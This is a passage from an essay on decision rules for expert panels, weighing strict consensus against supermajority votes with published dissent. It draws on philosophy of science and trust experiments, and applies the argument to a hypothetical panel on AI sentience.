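These reforms assume that a panel can speak as a body even though some members disagree with what it says. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore defended that idea in 2010, describing consensus as what the members agree to let stand as the group's view, even if some of them don't believe it. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller explains that a scientific community would do this by allowing dissent on the theory and aiming for agreement that the deliberation about it was adequate. The three doubters could then accept that the panel had heard them properly and that the view of the twelve may stand as the panel's, with their own reasons printed beside it.

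Beatty and Moore also think that good deliberation needs people who are committed to a dissenting view, which is a reason to invite firm sceptics. Under a strict consensus rule, a convenor who invites them will probably get no statement, so she has an incentive to leave them out. If a sceptic can't block the result, the convenor has less reason to exclude her. But the proposal fails if a holdout also refuses to accept the procedure, and Miller considers its practical prospects unproven.

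Defenders of a strict rule may answer that unanimity tells the public something a vote can't, because experts who all agree probably know. Miller's own theory, published in 2013, shows when this inference is sound. People can agree because they want to promote some other aim, because they have been lucky, or because the same source has misled them all. Agreement is a sign of knowledge once we can exclude these explanations, and he gives three conditions for that:

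- the experts use terms in the same way and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence;
- the evidence comes from several different methods and appears to converge;
- the people who agree are socially diverse, for example in who employs them and in their politics.

Miller illustrates the last condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. We should distrust it if tobacco companies had paid for all the studies behind it, even if they were many kinds of study. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees that social diversity is needed, and thinks strict methods for weighing evidence can do the same job.

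By these conditions, unanimity on a panel about AI sentience would mean little. Members would not share a standard, since one might call a 0.1% chance a realistic possibility and another might want 65%. They trust different theories, so the evidence doesn't converge for all of them. If many worked for AI developers, the third condition would fail as well. A strict rule would make such a panel's statements rare without making them much more trustworthy. Miller also points out that any large community will have dissenters. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is a scientific consensus that it does.

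### The price of a divided voice

The best argument for speaking with one voice is that people listen to it. In an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2019) found that telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming considerably raised their estimates of the agreement, but had much less effect on their support for action. In a survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a small sceptical minority among scientists could markedly reduce Americans' support for environmental policy.

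Some ways of admitting doubt can increase trust. In a 2019 experiment, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise. People who read a best and a worst case alongside the prediction trusted the scientists more than people who read the prediction alone. Adding only the worst case did not help. The advantage of giving both ends disappeared when the text also admitted that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. A panel might therefore lose less trust by publishing a range with two clear ends than by announcing that its members disagree. It is unclear whether this holds for a subject as unfamiliar as AI sentience, where people have no measurements to compare with the range.

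Many scientists who serve on assessments told the *Discerning Experts* team that they worried officials would mistake a difference of opinion for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others can exploit dissent. Companies with money at stake have a long record of paying people to cast doubt on research, and a developer could quote the three dissenters on an AI panel without mentioning the twelve.

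Miller describes a test, proposed by Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, that an editor could use to identify harmful dissent. Dissent counts as harmful when wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, the research protects producers from risk at the expense of the public, and the risks to producers and the public fall on different people. Dissent from a principled sceptic about AI would clearly not count as harmful, because she breaks no standard, but a study that a developer had designed to find nothing might count.

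Hulme reports the argument that officially recognising minority views can strengthen the authority of science by showing that the procedure was fair. A panel that hides a split also risks losing more trust later, when its members give interviews. Nobody seems to have tested whether these benefits of disclosing a split outweigh the immediate loss of persuasiveness, so a convenor has to guess.

### The change that would matter most for AI sentience

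For a panel on AI sentience, the most valuable change would be letting a fixed supermajority, such as 80%, adopt or reject the label, and publishing the count with the minority's reasons. It is the only reform that removes the firm sceptic's veto without giving an equally strong one to the firm believer. Reversing the default would transfer the veto from the sceptic to the believer. A right to record dissent helps only if the statement goes ahead. Rough consensus relies on a chair to judge whether the panel has answered an objection, which is especially difficult when the experts disagree about what would count as an answer.

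Publishing the count also matters more here than it would for a climate panel. If a panel fails to name a sentient system, no measurement will correct the error, so a published count may be the only way for outsiders to learn that most members wanted to name it. Published counts would also show a change of opinion, say from four members in fifteen to nine, well before it reached the threshold.

The main danger is a mistake that most members share. A convenor can reduce that risk by choosing members who hold different theories and work for different employers, and by requiring the majority to answer each dissent in writing, as the internet engineers do. These steps would make a false label less likely without restoring the veto. They would still do little for a system that only half the experts took seriously, and the panel's verdict would be less persuasive than a unanimous one.

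The panel would also have to adopt the rule early, before its members knew whom it would help. For example, the IPCC's rules allow votes on procedure if consensus fails, but Saudi Arabia and India, which both want later reports, asked in Bangkok for consensus on every decision. The Netherlands opposed any widening of the requirement. Changing the rules also takes agreement, so a government that gains from deadlock can block the reform that would end it.
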